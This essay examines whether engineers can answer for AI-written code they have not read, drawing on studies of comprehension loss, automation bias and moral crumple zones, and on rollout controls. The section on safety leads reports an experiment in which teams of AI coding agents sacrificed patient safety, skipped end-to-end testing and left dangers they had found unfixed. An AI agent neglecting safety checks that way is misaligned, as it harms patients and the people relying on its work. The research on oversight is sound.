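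In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group's games met more of the requirements, but these students scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, even though they could inspect each edit and read the agent's summaries. With the agent, novices submitted programs as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well. A manager therefore can't tell from a working program whether the person who signed for it could explain it.

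How people use a model probably matters as much as whether they use one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without a chat model. According to Anthropic's summary, those with the model averaged 50% on a quiz and those without it 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging, the skill an engineer needs when a live system fails. Developers who left all the coding to the model scored 39%, while those who had it write the code and then worked to understand the result scored 86%. These subgroups were small and the developers chose their own methods, so the careful ones might have scored well anyway.

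An engineer can ask a model to explain a program, but this may not make the program easier to understand. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants understood code equally well with and without AI help, averaging 3.22 and 3.23 out of four on a quiz. Their reaction times, a measure of mental workload, were 11.2% longer with the help.

Most of these experiments used students, small tasks or models that are now old. Better models make fewer mistakes, so people need to step in less often. But watching a better model write code doesn't necessarily teach people more about that code.

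### Trusting the report

An engineer who doesn't read code has to rely on what tools and agents report about it. People tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. An engineer makes an error of commission by believing an agent's false report that the shop refuses expired vouchers, and an error of omission by overlooking expired vouchers because no test covers them.

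Experts make these errors too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first made their own estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above an important threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right answers more often, but it made the errors larger. These numbers depend partly on how often the AI was wrong, so they don't apply directly to software.

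Workload also affects how well people check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military, in which people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to attend to. An engineer with thousands of unread lines to approve is in the same position.

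The best direct evidence for the accountability argument is a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. Bodkin and colleagues report that people in it who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Naming an engineer may therefore improve the checking, as long as the engineer has time and something to check against. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The voucher shop's engineer could work out the right price for ten awkward baskets before opening the agent's report. That would take a few minutes and wouldn't require reading any code.

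### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can also fail when the wrong person is blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. By taking the blame, the operator protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

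Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators made this serious mistake because they had misleading information from the control room. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running.

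Elish sees the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. On a highly automated aircraft, computers do most of the flying, and the pilots have to take over when something unusual happens. An engineer on call for an agent-written program is in a similar situation. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that the engineer may also have had less practice at debugging.

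Suppose a company tells an engineer to approve 7,000 lines of code written by agents each day. The company chose the model, the deadline and the number of agents, and its dashboard shows thousands of passed tests but not whether customers pay the right price. The engineer can't read all the code and still meet the deadline. If the software then overcharges customers, the engineer's signature makes it look as though the engineer was in control. Seemann's warning that blame usually falls on someone near the bottom of an organisation fits this case well.

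The moral crumple zone fits other cases badly. Martin and Stannard chose both to leave code unread and which checks to use, so blaming them if their programs fail isn't a mistake. The moral crumple zone is mainly a danger for engineers whose employer sets the pace and decides whether to release the code.

### Answering for a process

Defenders of unread code can point out that people have long answered for work they didn't inspect in detail. A senior surgeon answers for operations by trainees, because the surgeon decides who may operate and can take over. American chief executives certify their companies' accounts without checking every invoice, but they also answer for the controls that produce those accounts. Like managers and the engineers who seal plans for bridges, these surgeons and executives control how others work, have records of it, and can stop it.

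This reply refutes the claim that nobody can answer for code they haven't read. It also sets a high standard, because these people usually know their field well. Bodkin and colleagues note that regulators certify the knowledge of nuclear operators and drug manufacturers, but that those industries work with well-understood principles. A surgeon can also judge a trainee by years of results, while an engineer may have only weeks of results for an agent before a new model replaces it. The engineer should rerun the acceptance checks each time the model changes.

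The table shows how an engineer could get similar control over the voucher shop's software.

| Control | What the engineer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and acceptance checks | Decides what the program must do and what would block a release | Settles which voucher applies first and approves the 500 priced baskets |
| Staged release | Gives a new version to a few customers first | Sends 5% of sales through the new checkout |
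| Monitoring | Watches the results that customers care about | Sets an alarm on the average discount |
| Fast rollback | Keeps the old version ready and practises returning to it | Restores yesterday's checkout with one command |
| Audit trail | Keeps the instructions, model versions, test results and approvals | Finds every order that the faulty version priced and refunds the customers |

Majors makes the strongest case for relying on controls like these. She argues that people are forgetful, impatient and bad at spotting small details, so they are the least reliable part of validation. She also thinks teams have stored too much of what they know in code. She borrows a test from the programmer Chad Fowler, who asks engineers to imagine deleting a whole program. If they couldn't safely replace it, they don't know exactly what it has to do or how to tell whether a new version is right.

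Majors wants teams to record that knowledge in tests of behaviour, in real traffic they can replay, and in detailed monitoring. They could then throw code away and regenerate it. Honeycomb already treats some of its servers this way. It shuts down the oldest one in its data pipeline every Tuesday, so its engineers know they can rebuild it. Heavybit's *Ep. #10, The System Is More Than the Code with Charity Majors* lists what would outlast the code: the architecture, the constraints, the system's behaviour in production and the promises to users. An engineer could take responsibility for these without taking responsibility for every line of code.

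Honeycomb sells monitoring tools, so Majors has an interest in this view, but she qualifies it. She writes that she is not telling teams to drop code review now, and that the necessary tools don't exist yet. She also writes that engineers should have learned from painful database migrations to be humble about capturing everything users expect.

*Owning Code in the Age of AI*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, objects that if teams simply "ship fast and observe", users pay for the speed. How much they pay depends on the controls. Suppose an alarm sounds after $k$ failures, a full release would cause $\lambda$ failures an hour, a share $s$ of customers has the new version, and the team needs $T$ hours to roll it back. The number of failures is then about

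$$k + s\lambda T.$$

With $k = 5$, $\lambda = 100$ and $T = 6$, a full release causes 605 failures and a release to 5% of customers causes 35. Staged release and fast rollback shrink the second term, but the first stays at five failures, which is far too many if a single one could kill someone. If nobody notices that a voucher takes off 11% instead of 10%, the alarm never sounds. A staged release would probably have missed the hidden fault in Microsoft's July fix too. The objection therefore holds for dangerous or silent failures, but it is much weaker for failures that a team can see quickly and fix.

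### A safety lead among agents

When several people share a job, each may assume that someone else is checking the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found that AI agents do this too (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026). In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible.

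A team of one manager agent and eight coding agents usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and less likely to fix dangers they found. Neither having them review one another's work nor telling every agent that it was personally responsible reliably helped.

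Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team across the five models. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. About three quarters of the lead's effect disappeared once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. In a second task, a news recommender, a lead without the specification helped less consistently, and failure to take those steps explained less of the gap.

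This is a good reason to name a safety lead in a team of agents, but it doesn't show that naming a person works the same way. No people took part, and every agent was a Claude model. A person in the role may be tired, want a promotion or worry about holding up a release. The lead also did much more than sign, because its job was to make sure the whole system was safe and to repair it. An engineer who approves unread code without testing it is more like the agents that assumed the problem was someone else's. Finally, the experiment measured how agents balanced two conflicting goals, not how many bugs they left in.

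### When a signature is more than a formality

An engineer can meaningfully sign for unread code under these conditions:

1. The engineer decided what the program must do, and can say which failures the checks would miss.
2. The engineer can refuse a release without risking their job, and has time to look into doubts.
3. Failures become visible quickly, and the team can undo the harm.
4. Somebody can diagnose and repair the program, even if the agent that wrote it can't.
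5. The records show who decided what, so that blame doesn't simply fall on the last person to sign.

Stannard's command parser comes close to meeting these conditions, and the voucher shop could. The engineer with 7,000 lines a day and a fixed deadline fails the second condition. Software for a radiation machine fails the third, so its engineers need to read the code, prove the properties that matter, or both.

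Companies can test whether their own sign-offs meet these conditions. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI laboratories, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, who must answer without AI help. If they fail, any release that depends on the work stops until they have learned what they were missing. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because $1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 0.99$. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The proposed audits require a thorough understanding of how the code behaves, and many engineers who hadn't read it would therefore fail. A company that allows unread code could instead ask the engineer what the checks don't cover, and what they would do if the average discount doubled overnight.

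A harsher test is to plant faults in practice releases, using faults that the automatic checks miss, and count how many of the releases the engineers stop. If they let 60 out of 60 through, the 95% upper bound on the share they would catch is about 5%, and their signatures add almost nothing to the checks. The company could also pick some engineers at random to read the code first, to see how much reading adds.

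It could do the same for repairs. Engineers would take charge of a real system, and half of them would read its code beforehand. All of them would then diagnose the same failures with and without an agent's help. If those who hadn't read the code repaired the system as quickly and safely as the others, Naur's point about lost understanding would be a much weaker objection to signing for unread code.
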